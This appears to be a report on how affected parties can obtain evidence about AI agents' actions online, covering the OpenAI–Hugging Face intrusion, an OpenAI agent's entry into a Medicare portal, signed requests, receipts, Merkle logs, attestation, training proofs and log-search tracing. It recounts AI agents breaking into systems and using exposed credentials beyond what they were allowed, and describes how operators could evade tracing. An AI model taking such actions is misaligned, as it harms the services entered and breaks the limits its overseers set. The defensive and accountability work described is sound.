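The companies finally connected their two investigations through stolen credentials. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials that OpenAI had found in its own records, and Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them. Neither company could have made this match from its own records alone. A proposed protocol for searching providers' logs is meant to address this problem.

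The companies' early statements did not make clear who had noticed what first. OpenAI (2026) wrote on 21 July that its security team had discovered the activity "internally". ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* says that Reuters, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had no idea what had happened until after the attack was contained. According to Smith's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face*, OpenAI complained of "several inaccuracies" in Reuters' report but did not name them. OpenAI's later timeline is compatible with both versions, because its own alert revealed the agents' activity, but only on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended and three days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

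On 30 July, Hugging Face also corrected its published account of an outside system involved in the attack. The system had the name of CyberGym, a public test of hacking skills, but according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, an unknown third party had set it up and named it. Like a user-agent string, the name didn't prove who was responsible.

Other companies learned of their involvement from OpenAI. A week after its first announcement, OpenAI disclosed that the models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident. It published its full technical report on 26 August. OpenAI said the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research released their own investigation of the models' behaviour the same day.

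### The Medicare portal

In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending entered non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, is responsible for the portal. The Australian government learned of the breach in September, when OpenAI told it. Most of the timeline comes from documents tabled in parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) summarises.

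| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who then knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 a.m. | The agent entered the portal. | Apparently nobody |
| By 12 August | OpenAI recorded the incident after reviewing "billions" of agent runs. | OpenAI's security team |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emailed an inbox for security tips from the public. | No additional people, because the email went unnoticed |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Services Australia found the email in a daily check. | The agency's cybersecurity team |
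| 14 September | The team began to check the report. | Other technology executives at the agency |
| 15 September | The team confirmed that the portal had a vulnerability. | |
| About 19 September | The news reached the top of government. | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public. | Everyone |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that Albanese dated the breach to 18 June. The 18 June and 19 June dates can both be right, because 4 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia was 11 a.m. on 18 June in San Francisco.

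Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). OpenAI's email came 83 days after the breach. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI may not have known about the breach. The other 29 are harder to excuse because OpenAI had already recorded the incident. Services Australia then took a day and a half to notice the email.

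By 15 September, the agency had confirmed for itself that the vulnerability existed. This made OpenAI's account credible but didn't show what the agent had done with the vulnerability. To find that out, the government depended on OpenAI's records and any traces left on its own server.

The government's and OpenAI's public accounts also seemed to disagree. Albanese said the agent had written files to an internal server. On 24 September, Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reported that OpenAI's published account didn't corroborate this. But OpenAI had told Services Australia in its 10 September email that the model had created "a small test file" and read it back, which was a fuller admission than the public had seen. Forensic investigators were still examining whether the agent had written anything else.

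OpenAI's email also said that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed patient records or personal information. Novaknown reports that the government agreed there was no such evidence. Such a review can miss things, and *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that the incident might have compromised three other government systems.

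By December the government had set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review. It plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

### Which evidence worked

The quickest admission came in the case of the stolen credentials. OpenAI announced its role one day after the credentials revealed the link, because they appeared in both companies' records. Reddit's test post works in a similar way, but Reddit knows only what it published and what Perplexity answered. Google, the scraping companies and Perplexity hold the records of what happened in between.

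Amazon might have lost its injunction even with better evidence of what the agent did, because the appeal was decided on who was legally responsible for the visits. In rulings issued within five days of each other, Judge Engelmayer accepted that Perplexity might have bypassed Google's defences itself, while the Ninth Circuit treated it as the supplier of a tool that its users controlled. The rulings don't contradict each other, because the courts applied different laws to different products. An affected party still has to decide early which law it will rely on, because that determines what it needs to prove.

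Perplexity has often defended itself by pointing to another party: the companies that collected the data in the Reddit case, the user in the Amazon case, and BrowserBase in the dispute with Cloudflare. Common Crawl had no intermediary to point to, because publishers could find their articles in its own archive. It instead defended what it had told the publishers.

OpenAI admitted the breach to Australia without any accusation from the government. It found the breach by searching its own records, and nothing in the published timeline suggests that Services Australia had noticed it in the 83 days before the email. Publicly known incidents are therefore a skewed sample. They include intrusions that a victim detected or a provider chose to report, but not those that neither side found or that a provider kept to itself.

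## Signatures, receipts and proofs an agent could supply

After the Medicare breach, the Australian government could check little of OpenAI's account for itself. A provider that left a newspaper's archive alone also has no easy way to convince the newspaper of that. Cryptography can supply some of the proof without giving outsiders access to the provider's systems. Signed requests already identify the company behind some agents' visits. Tamper-evident logs and attestation could show more about how a crawler behaved, but they are not widely used. Proofs about what a large model trained on still require far too much computation to be practical.

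### Signed requests

A digital signature depends on a pair of keys. The provider signs with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out how agents can sign web requests in this way, using a protocol known as Web Bot Auth. A signed request for the 1998 flood article could look like this, with invented values and shortened codes:

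```
GET /archive/1998/flood.html
Host: newspaper.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1796220451;expires=1796220751;keyid="kX3v...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:Zq81...:
```

The newspaper's server checks the request in four steps:

1. It reads the address in `Signature-Agent` and fetches the provider's public keys from there, unless it already has a copy.
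2. It picks the key that `keyid` identifies.
3. It checks that the signature matches the parts listed in `Signature-Input`, which here are the type of request, the site, the page and the signer's address.
4. It checks the time. This signature expires 300 seconds after the agent created it.

The draft lets a provider sign only the site's name and the provider's own address, but such a signature is poor evidence of a forbidden fetch. It would fit a request for any page on the site, so the provider could object that the editor had copied it from a permitted visit to the home page. But the signature on a request that Willison examined, sent by ChatGPT's agent in August 2025, covered the page and was valid for an hour.

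The editor should also store these headers together with the provider's public key, because an ordinary log leaves out the headers and providers replace their keys from time to time. Even then, a provider could deny that the key was ever its own, because the encrypted connection that delivered the key proves its origin only to the newspaper's server. A dated copy of the key held by an independent party would make this denial much harder.

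A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed the request. Meunier and Major point out that it doesn't show whether the agent is benign or the site has authorised the visit. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) notes that an ordinary script can also use an agent's identity. And a provider can sign its requests while ignoring robots.txt. Search Engine Journal reports that Google-Agent, which visits websites for users, does both. If Google-Agent signed a request for an article in the closed archive, the editor would know whose agent sent it, but would still have to argue about whether the rule applied to that agent.

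Signatures could also help a site identify intermediaries such as BrowserBase, the cloud browser service in Perplexity's dispute with Cloudflare. Under the draft, the agent and the cloud browser can each sign the same request, so the site would see both names. However, the second signature shows only that the browser company forwarded the agent's request, not that the agent had authorised the company to do so.

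### Who signs, and how far the standard has come

*The 2025 AI Agent Index (2026)* examined 30 agents and found that only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Several others have started since, but most sign only part of their traffic or their signing is hard to confirm.

| Company | State of signing |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT's cloud browser signs its requests. |
| Google | Some requests from Google-Agent carry a signature, as an experiment. |
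| Anchor | The company publishes keys for its agent browser. |
| Amazon | Its AgentCore browser reportedly signs by default. |

The OpenAI entry comes from the company's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, which also says that Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel check the signatures automatically. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* advises site owners to keep using addresses, DNS lookups and user-agent strings alongside the signatures. Anchor's keys appear in Cloudflare's *The Web Browser for AI Agents*. The evidence for Amazon is the weakest because it comes from a software vendor's page, Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory*.

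OpenAI's page covers only the cloud browser. For a training crawler such as GPTBot, the editor would still compare the address in the log with OpenAI's published list.

An IETF working group adopted the Web Bot Auth draft on 1 September 2026. According to the blog post *web-bot-auth*, the group had planned to send its specifications for approval by 30 April, so it is well behind schedule. The draft can still change.

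Checking signatures adds little overhead. Chowdhury (2026), in *terms.txt*, measured an extra 0.2 milliseconds and 392 bytes of headers per request. The agent keeps its private key secret, and the signature need not reveal anything about the user who sent the agent.

### Receipts that both sides can keep

A signed request gives the newspaper evidence about the provider. A *receipt*, a signed record of an action that a second party can check later, also gives the provider evidence about the newspaper. Chowdhury's proposal combines the two:

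1. The site publishes a file of terms. The newspaper's could allow search and refuse training for everything under /archive/.
2. The agent signs its request together with a stated purpose, such as "search".
3. If the terms allow that purpose, the server delivers the page with a receipt that it has signed. The receipt names the operator, the page, the purpose, the time and the version of the terms. It also contains a *hash* of the agent's signature, a short code that would change if the signature did.
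4. The server adds the receipt to a hash chain, a log in which each entry includes a hash of the one before. If anyone later alters an old entry, the hashes after it no longer match.

The version of the terms on the receipt would show which rules were in force when a crawler visited, which was hard to determine in the log studies. An honest provider could use the receipt to show that the newspaper allowed the visit at the time.

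A company may state its purpose as "search" and then train on the page, and Chowdhury concedes that the exchange can't stop this. But the newspaper would then have a false statement signed by the company, which an ordinary log line from a search crawler doesn't provide.

Chowdhury ran a prototype on one processor core and measured the following costs:

| Request | Added time | Headers |
|---|---|---|
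| Signature check only | 0.20 ms | 392 bytes |
| Signed search request, with receipt | 0.34 ms | 458 bytes |
| Paid page, with proof of the user's permission and receipt | 0.65 ms | 1,206 bytes |

A million requests a day, at 0.34 milliseconds each, would take less than six minutes of processor time. The test ran on a single machine without encryption or a real network, so it doesn't show how the system would perform on a busy public site.

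*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes Sello, a receipt system for a different user, the agent's owner, who wants to know what the agent did. The service the agent calls signs a receipt, encrypts it so that only the owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log. Each receipt was 467 bytes long and took about 0.45 milliseconds to create and 0.28 to check on a laptop.

Many earlier proposals, including Agent Receipts and Pipelock, put the signing key on the operator's side, so an operator that wanted to hide a visit could sign a false record or sign nothing. Under Sello, the newspaper would sign instead. Figuera acknowledges that no service had adopted the system by mid-2026 and that services have little reason to. A newspaper that wants evidence about its visitors arguably has more reason than other services, but it could get most of that evidence from its own copies of signed requests.

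Neither system creates a receipt for a visitor that presents itself as Chrome and doesn't sign anything.

### Proving what a log contains

Suppose a provider keeps a log of every page its crawler fetches. The editor wants to know whether the archive is in the log, but the provider doesn't want to publish a list of millions of addresses. A *Merkle tree* lets the provider answer questions about single entries without publishing the rest.

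Take a day on which the crawler visited only four sites, which the provider sorts alphabetically:

| Position | Entry | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | bakery.example | *h*₁ |
| 2 | museum.example | *h*₂ |
| 3 | school.example | *h*₃ |
| 4 | zoo.example | *h*₄ |

The provider hashes *h*₁ and *h*₂ together to get *h*₁₂, and *h*₃ and *h*₄ to get *h*₃₄. It then hashes *h*₁₂ and *h*₃₄ together to get a single code, the *root*, which it publishes at the end of the day. Changing any entry would change the root.

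To prove that school.example is in the log, the provider sends that entry along with *h*₄ and *h*₁₂. Anyone can hash the entry to get *h*₃, combine it with *h*₄ to get *h*₃₄, and combine that with *h*₁₂. If the result equals the published root, the entry was in the log. The proof for this four-entry log includes two hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. Since 2²⁰ is slightly over a million, a proof for a log of a million entries includes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at the usual 32 bytes each.

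Sorting the log also lets the provider prove that a site is absent. Alphabetically, newspaper.example would fall between museum.example and school.example. The provider proves that those two entries are at positions 2 and 3, so there can be no entry for the newspaper between them. For a million entries, this takes two proofs containing about 40 hashes in total. The editor learns the names of two other sites and nothing else about the log.

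The proof is reliable only if the provider publishes the root before anyone asks. Otherwise, it could build a new tree that leaves the newspaper out. The provider also has to show everyone the same root, which independent witnesses can confirm by signing it. And someone has to check that the whole tree is sorted, because the provider could otherwise hide the newspaper's entry after zoo.example. An auditor with access to the log could do this check once for all sites.

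Browsers and certificate companies already use Merkle trees to detect wrongly issued web certificates. *Right to History* (2026) applies the same technique to the actions of AI agents on their owner's computer. It cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 KB of proof.

### Why a perfect log can still leave out a visit

Signatures and hash chains protect the entries in a log, but they can't reveal an action that the log's writer never recorded. If a second machine fetched 500 of the newspaper's archive articles and logged nothing, the provider's log, its root and its proof of absence would be the same as if the crawler had stayed away. The editor couldn't use them to tell which had happened. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) turns this argument into a general proof.

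In an experiment that Zhao cites, Dai and colleagues tampered with agents' records 28 times by leaving out actions or inventing them. A hash chain kept by the agent's own software detected none of the 28 cases, while a log kept outside that software detected all of them.

*Mandato (2026)* proposes a chained log of agents' actions and claims that an auditor can, without trusting the operator, verify that the log is complete. This can be true only of actions that pass through the component that writes the log. The system's method of protecting personal data is more useful here. It stores a hash of a sensitive value instead of the value itself, and the operator can reveal the value later if a dispute requires it.

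The newspaper's server log can serve as an outside record, because every direct visit to the site has to reach that server or a service working for it. If the editor holds even one signed request, such as one for the flood article on 3 October, that is missing from the provider's log, then the provider's log is incomplete. A thousand matching entries wouldn't prove that it is complete, because an unsigned visit could be missing from the provider's log and the newspaper's log wouldn't show who made it.

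### Attestation of the crawler's software

A signature identifies a provider but not the program that made the request. *Attestation*, a signed statement by computer hardware about which software it is running, can fill this gap. For a crawler, it could work as follows:

1. The provider publishes the crawler's code, including the part that reads robots.txt and skips forbidden pages.
2. The crawler runs in a protected area of the processor, which computes a hash of the program as it loads it.
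3. An auditor sends the machine a random number, and the processor signs the hash together with that number. The number prevents the provider from reusing an old statement.
4. The auditor checks the signature against the chip manufacturer's published keys, then compares the hash with one computed from the published code.

The provider can keep its list of planned visits and the collected pages secret, but it must reveal how its crawler treats declarations. This would help owners, who could see in the code, for example, that Applebot follows rules written for Googlebot.

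The provider could also store its Web Bot Auth key inside the protected area, where only the checked program can use it. Every request signed with that key would then come from software that reads the rules, and the newspaper wouldn't need to contact the crawler's hardware.

Attestation is faster than cryptographic proofs, but Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) point out in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that it requires trusting the chip's maker and the design of the protected area. Nobody seems to have published measurements for an attested crawler, and no large AI company is known to run one.

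Even a perfect attestation covers only the machines that take part. A provider could run attested crawlers for sites that check, and collect the same pages with unattested machines. It could also buy the archive from a scraping company, or use a copy it made before the editor added the rule. Attesting the crawler also does not verify what happens to a page after it leaves the protected area, unless the storage and training systems are attested too.

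### Proofs about training data

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a provider show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data it used. For training, the provider *commits* to its dataset by publishing a code such as a Merkle root, so that it can't swap the data later. It commits to the finished model in the same way, then proves that training on the committed data produced that model.

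*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit that also lets an auditor request the result of any calculation on the dataset or the model. The provider first proves the link between the two, then answers each request with a proof that the result is correct. The newspaper could ask how many documents in the dataset contain its reference number, and the provider could prove that none do without showing any documents to outsiders.

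The first step is difficult because it requires so much computation. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that most early systems handled only simple models, and gives timings for one of them, VeriML. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report the computation required by another system, Kaizen, along with results for their own. Xia and colleagues collected figures for larger language models, including VeriLoRA's.

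| System | What it proves | Model | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriML | Training on a batch of 128 images | A small image classifier | 16.7 seconds, compared with 1.5 for the calculation itself |
| Kaizen | One training step | VGG-11, an older image model | About 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step | 3 to 13 billion parameters | 2 to 4 minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself |
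| zkLLMPoT | The finished model's loss on chosen text | 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters | 41 to 59 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | The same | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds |

The systems ran on different hardware and prove different things, so the times are not a ranking. VeriLoRA's figures give a rough idea of how impractical it would be to prove full training. If the proof took 1,000 times as much computation as the training, a provider that trained a model for 90 days would need nearly 250 years on the same machines to prove it. More machines could shorten the wait but not reduce the total work. The true factor may be even higher, because VeriLoRA proves a kind of fine-tuning that needs little computation and changes only a small addition to the model.

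Proving fine-tuning is much more realistic. At VeriLoRA's speed, proving a run of 1,000 steps would take between 34 and 69 hours. A company that adapts an open model to news writing could prove which articles it used for fine-tuning, but not what the original developer used.

### A proof for the marker test

zkLLMPoT doesn't link a model to its training data, but it could let the editor run the ranking test for the newspaper's reference numbers on a commercial model that doesn't reveal its probabilities. The provider first commits to the model's weights. The editor then sends all 1,000 numbers, and the provider returns the loss for each with a proof. The provider can't adjust the model after seeing the numbers, and the editor never sees the weights.

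The ranking test gives stronger evidence that the model memorised a text than a low loss on that text alone, which is the sign Liang and colleagues suggest. If each reference number needed its own proof at the measured speed, the test would take about 36 hours for a model with 13 billion parameters. It might be quicker, because the speed was measured on texts of 512 tokens and a reference number is much shorter.

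The published times cover only the main operations in the model, so a complete proof would take longer. The proof also applies to a copy of the model with rounded weights, and the rounding might obscure slight memorization of the number. And the provider learns the 999 secret numbers, so the newspaper needs a new set for the next test.

A dishonest provider could also commit to a different model from the one its customers use. To rule this out, the provider could prove that the committed model wrote particular chatbot answers. Such proofs are improving quickly. Xia and colleagues list a vendor's report of 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion parameters.

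### One request from a newspaper

Suppose the editor writes to an AI company in December 2026 and asks for proof that it neither fetched nor used the archive. That request is too vague to check. The editor therefore follows Zhao's method and first specifies the policy, the period, the records, who writes those records, and what would settle the question. The claim is now that between 1 October and 30 November 2026 the company's crawlers fetched no page under /archive/, and that the model it released on 1 December was not trained on any of those pages. One genuine signed request for an archive page in that period would disprove the first half of the claim.

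The editor searches the newspaper's saved requests and finds no archive requests signed by the company. There are 400 archive visits from something that looks like Chrome.

The company then supplies proofs of absence from its crawl log. Its crawler visits other parts of the newspaper's site with permission, so a log sorted by site wouldn't help. If the company sorts the log by full page address, any archive pages would be listed together. Two neighbouring entries such as /about.html and /arts/index.html then show that the log has no entries under /archive/. With a million entries a day, the proofs for all 61 days come to about 78 KB.

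Next, the company uses attestation to show that the machines holding its signing key run a crawler that checks robots.txt. This makes it unlikely that those machines fetched the archive by mistake or ignored the rule. The attestation doesn't show who made the 400 visits from Chrome, which could have come from readers, another company or an unattested machine.

The second half of the claim is harder to prove. The company can commit to its training set and prove that no document in it has an archive address. But a scraper's copy of the flood article would have a different address, and a search for exact text would miss a copy with one changed comma. For a large model, proving that the company trained on this dataset and no other would also take too much computation.

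| Part of the claim | Best available evidence | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| The crawlers fetched no archive page | Proofs of absence, and no signed request in the newspaper's records | A visit that the company neither signed nor logged |
| The crawlers obey robots.txt | Attestation | Other machines, or purchases from a scraper |
| The training set contains no archive page | Proof of absence from the committed set | A copy under another address, or training on a different set |
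| The model has not memorised the archive | Proven losses for the reference numbers | Training that left too faint a trace |

Zhao would call the whole claim undecidable, meaning here that the records neither support nor contradict it. The signed log is still useful to the editor. If a whistleblower or a court later uncovers an unlogged crawler, the company can't claim that the log was only an informal summary, because the roots it published in advance fixed its account of what its crawlers had done each day.

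### Objections and replies

Most small publishers could avoid the work of checking signatures by leaving it to the service that already delivers their pages, since Vercel and Cloudflare verify signatures automatically. A publisher with its own server would need new software, though Chowdhury's prototype took only about 550 lines of code. Each signed request carries 458 bytes of headers, so a million requests a day would add less than half a gigabyte to the day's records. The drawback of relying on a delivery service is that the evidence is then in that company's records.

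A more serious worry is that sites will begin to refuse everyone who doesn't sign. Meunier and Major write that a site can't infer anything about a visitor from a missing signature, since the visitor may be a person, an archive or a bot. They give sites no grounds to treat unsigned visitors worse, but they can't prevent it. Chowdhury's terms file has a setting that turns unsigned visitors away.

*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) offers a partial reply. It finds that a few intermediaries already turn agents away on behalf of many sites. Large companies can identify themselves by owning blocks of internet addresses, but this is expensive for research tools and small developers. Signatures would let any operator prove its identity without buying addresses. Chowdhury adds that a site that can tell a research crawler from a commercial one no longer has to block both. These arguments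 cover small operators willing to sign, but not readers with unusual browsers. Chowdhury's design would let sites protect those readers by requiring signatures only for particular pages.

The last objection is that signatures and receipts can expose the people who use agents. If each user's agent had its own key, websites could follow that person from site to site. Meunier and Major therefore recommend that a key represent a company or a service, never an individual. Receipts carry more risk because they record which page someone's agent read. In Chowdhury's system, a subscriber's agent shows each site a different pseudonym, so two sites can't easily compare their records. Sello encrypts the contents of its receipts, but its public log still reveals which service signed each one and includes a code that links all the receipts from the same authorisation. A newspaper that only wants to check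 compliance can avoid most of these risks by not recording users, because the provider's signature already identifies the company responsible for the visit.

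## Evidence held by the provider: log searches, audits and duties to disclose

Providers' ordinary logs hold much of what an affected party wants to know, such as which account ran an agent and what text the model received. But the editor can't see those logs, and the provider doesn't know which of its many sessions opened the newspaper's archive last night. *Who Owns This Agent* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to match a visit like this to the provider's session.

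### Tracing an agent to an account

Suppose a visitor that looks like Chrome copies hundreds of archive articles every night, and the editor wants to find out who runs it. The protocol adds an *authority*, such as a police unit or a platform's abuse team, which providers trust to make requests on behalf of affected parties. It would work as follows:

1. The newspaper reports the visits to the authority.
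2. The authority creates a marker and arranges for it to appear on a page that the agent will probably open next.
3. The newspaper's server records when the agent fetches that page, say at 2:14 a.m.
4. The authority sends the marker and a short time window, such as 2:12 to 2:16, to each participating provider.
5. Each provider searches the text that its models received in that window and ranks the sessions that match.
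6. A provider that finds a match can warn or suspend the account itself, or pass the result to the authority for an investigation.

The authority never sees unrelated sessions, and operators don't have to register their agents beforehand. In the Hugging Face intrusion, the stolen credentials appeared in both companies' records and happened to serve as the marker.

The authority can easily get a marker to an agent that answers messages, but it has to guess where an agent that browses on its own will go next. If the guess is wrong, the agent never reads the marker and the search finds nothing, but nobody is wrongly accused.

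### Exact text and meaning as markers

The simplest marker is a random code, like the canaries on the trap pages. The provider searches for that exact text. In the tests by Chocron and colleagues, the search found every code that had reached the model.

Many agents clean up or summarise a page before the model reads it, which removes some codes. When a language model did the cleaning, the visible codes reported in the study still survived more than 60% of the time. A phone agent that turns speech into text could also transcribe a code incorrectly.

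The second kind of marker is a combination of general properties, which can survive a summary. The researchers listed 28 such properties for web pages, including travel content, health content, a discussion forum and a photo gallery. The authority secretly draws *k* of them at random and has an AI model rewrite the page to include them. If *K* is the set it drew and *F* is the set that the provider's software detects in a session, the session matches when

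|*F* ∩ *K*| ≥ *m*.

To match, a session must contain at least *m* of the *k* chosen properties. Suppose the authority draws travel, health, forum, photo gallery and charity, and the software detects travel, health, forum, charity and online shop. The session has four of the five chosen properties, so it matches if *m* is 4 but not if *m* is 5. There are 98,280 ways to draw five properties from 28, so an operator can't easily guess the combination.

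This kind of marker would be awkward for a newspaper. The editor could add a reference number to an article about a flood without changing its meaning, but making the page also resemble a travel site and a forum would distort the article visitors see.

### Detection rates and false matches

The researchers tested meaning-based markers on synthetic conversations, web pages from Common Crawl, and sessions in which an AI agent attempted 15 hacking exercises built for the study. The last column below shows how many false matches to expect in a hypothetical window with 10,000 unrelated sessions, based on the markers' false-match rates.

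| Setting | Properties planted | Properties needed for a match | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched | False matches in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 5 | 4 | 96.9% | 10.6% | 1,060 |
| Web pages | 5 | 5 | 86.3% | 2.0% | 200 |
| Web pages | 7 | 6 | 76.7% | 0.23% | 23 |
| Conversations | 5 | 3 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 150 |
| Conversations | 9 | 6 | 79.0% | 0.20% | 20 |
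| Hacking exercises | 5 | 4 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 360 |
| Hacking exercises | 7 | 7 | 96.9% | 1.8% | 180 |

Even the strictest web setting would produce 23 false matches alongside at most one correct one. The matches are therefore leads for the provider's staff to check, and a single match doesn't justify suspending an account. A random code produces almost no false matches, so it gives much better evidence when the operator isn't trying to hide.

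A second search on another night, with new properties, would shorten the list. But as with repeated flags from a bot detector, both searches would probably make some of the same errors, such as matching a travel agency's agent that reads travel pages every night.

The detection rates may also be too optimistic. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the software more text to find the properties in. The false-match rate for hacking comes from only 150 sessions, and the researchers set that detector's sensitivity after seeing how different settings performed.

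The time and computing power needed for a search are less clear. Chocron and colleagues timed only the search for exact codes, on collections of 2,000 to 13,000 web sessions. The time grew in proportion to the number of sessions, and searching the text in the tokenised form that models use was about twice as fast as searching ordinary characters. A meaning-based search would need more computing power because the provider has to run a classifier on every session in the window. Chocron and colleagues suggest building on the lightweight classifiers that providers already run for safety monitoring, but they didn't measure how much computing power this would need.

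### Operators who resist tracing

An operator who wants to stay hidden can alter what the agent reads before the text reaches the provider. Exact codes offer little protection against this. Meaning-based markers did much better on web pages, which tend to express the same theme in several places. They did worst in short conversations, where detection fell from 96.4% to 19.2% when five properties were planted and the operator knew the full list they came from. Planting more properties improved detection.

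Resisting the search also worsened the operator's own results. In a separate conversation test, the altered messages were about twice as long and had lost more than a quarter of their names and numbers. Agents also solved fewer of the hacking exercises. A scammer might accept these losses, and a well-equipped operator can avoid the search by running an open model on its own machines.

The method therefore works best with careless operators, such as a company whose badly configured price-monitoring agent overloads a website. Many complaints about crawling may be of this kind, and a random code would usually be enough for them.

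### What the protocol takes for granted

The protocol assumes an honest provider. This assumption is reasonable when the editor is looking for one of the provider's customers, since the provider has no strong reason to protect a customer who breaks its rules. It is much less reasonable when the editor suspects the provider's own crawler or assistant.

An authority could partly test a provider's honesty by opening an ordinary account, having its own agent read a marked page, and asking the provider to find that session. It could also ask the provider to search for a marker it never placed. A provider that missed the session or claimed to find the unused marker would lose credibility. Passing both tests would show that the search works on customer sessions, but not that it covers the company's internal systems. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, so a search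 limited to customer accounts might have missed the attack.

The provider must also still have the logs. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach 83 days after it happened, so a provider that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had no logs of it left to search. Under some business contracts, the provider keeps no prompts. Longer retention would help affected parties but expose more of users' private conversations to leaks and legal demands.

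Log searches also need safeguards against misuse. For example, a company could place a marker on a page of advice for whistleblowers and then ask the provider who had read it. Under the protocol, the provider answers only authenticated requests with a legitimate basis, limits how many it accepts, and records them for later audit. Chocron and colleagues also want any match reviewed through the provider's abuse process or a legal process before anyone acts on it.

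The provider keeps each request secret from the operator, which prevents a scammer from learning of an investigation and disappearing. But secrecy also denies an innocent person the protection of being able to object to the search. Telling people about a search once it has cleared them would restore some of that protection. The design depends heavily on the authority's judgement, and a site owner who can't persuade the authority to take the case gets no search.

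### Was my page read after I forbade it?

The editor may not need to know who ran the agent, and could ask only whether the provider's systems received a particular page after the newspaper closed it. The provider could reply with a count and the dates without naming any account, which would greatly reduce the risk to innocent users.

To prepare for such a request, the editor would publish the ban, wait two days as with a trap page, and then add a new random code to a visible sentence on the closed page. A month later, the editor would ask the provider to search for the code.

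This search covers 30 days instead of four minutes, which is 10,800 times as long. At the hypothetical rate of 10,000 sessions per four minutes, it would cover 108 million sessions, and the first web setting in the table would wrongly match over 11 million of them. Only an exact code would work, such as 16 random hexadecimal characters, which would hardly ever appear by accident. The provider would still have to run a much larger search.

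A match would prove that the model received the text, but not that the provider's software fetched it, since a subscriber might have copied the article into a chat. When an outside developer runs the agent, the provider sees only what that developer sends to the model, not which website the text came from. To find out whether its own software fetched the article, the provider would have to compare the match with its fetchers' records.

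Searching only model inputs could also miss a violation, because a training crawler can fetch and store a page without any model reading it that month. The provider would need to search its crawl logs and stored pages as well. If an honest provider found nothing in all three places, the editor would have fairly strong evidence that no violation occurred. That conclusion could still be wrong, mainly if the software had stripped out the code or the provider had deleted the relevant logs.

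### What providers state publicly

Until providers offer such searches, affected parties have to rely on published documentation. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, the most recent edition, recorded what the developers of 30 widely used agents had disclosed by the end of 2025.

| What the documentation shows | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A stable name and address ranges that sites can check | 7 |
| A name like Chrome's, with home or local addresses | 6 |
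| A promise that the company's crawlers respect robots.txt | 6 |
| No clear statement on robots.txt, CAPTCHAs or how the agent gets web pages | 16 |
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that it is an AI | 21 |

Providers of business agents usually leave disclosure to the customer. Browser Use even advertises that its agent can get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human".

The Index counts what companies have written and doesn't test how their agents behave. It may also have missed some statements, since only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments on their entries. An agent with no documented policy may still obey robots.txt. Liu and colleagues, for example, found no promise that Meta's training crawler would obey the file, but it did so on their test sites.

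That study counted crawlers instead of products. Of the 21, nine had published addresses and eleven had documentation with a promise to respect robots.txt. ClaudeBot had no published addresses then, but Anthropic now links to a list of its crawlers' addresses. An editor who relied on the 2025 study would miss this check.

The current documentation from the two companies differs in several ways:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
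|---|---|---|
| Addresses | A published list | A separate list for each bot |
| Training and search crawlers | Respect robots.txt | Site owners can control them through robots.txt |
| Fetches for users | Respect robots.txt | robots.txt "may not apply" |
| CAPTCHAs | Promises that its crawlers won't try to bypass them | No statement in the crawler documentation |

Anthropic also invites site owners to email it if they think its crawlers aren't working as described, using an address that includes the domain they are asking about. The editor can use this to ask about the newspaper's own case, though Anthropic doesn't promise to search its logs or reveal what it finds. Blocking ClaudeBot signals that the site's "future materials" should be excluded from training data, so articles collected before the ban may stay in it.

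An OpenAI help page for advertisers states that the company's crawlers respect robots.txt and that crawling stops "immediately" if the file disallows access. The developer documentation makes an exception for ChatGPT-User, which OpenAI says does not crawl the web automatically. The two pages are compatible if OpenAI doesn't count ChatGPT-User as a crawler, so an editor who quoted the advertisers' page in a complaint about ChatGPT-User would have a weak case.

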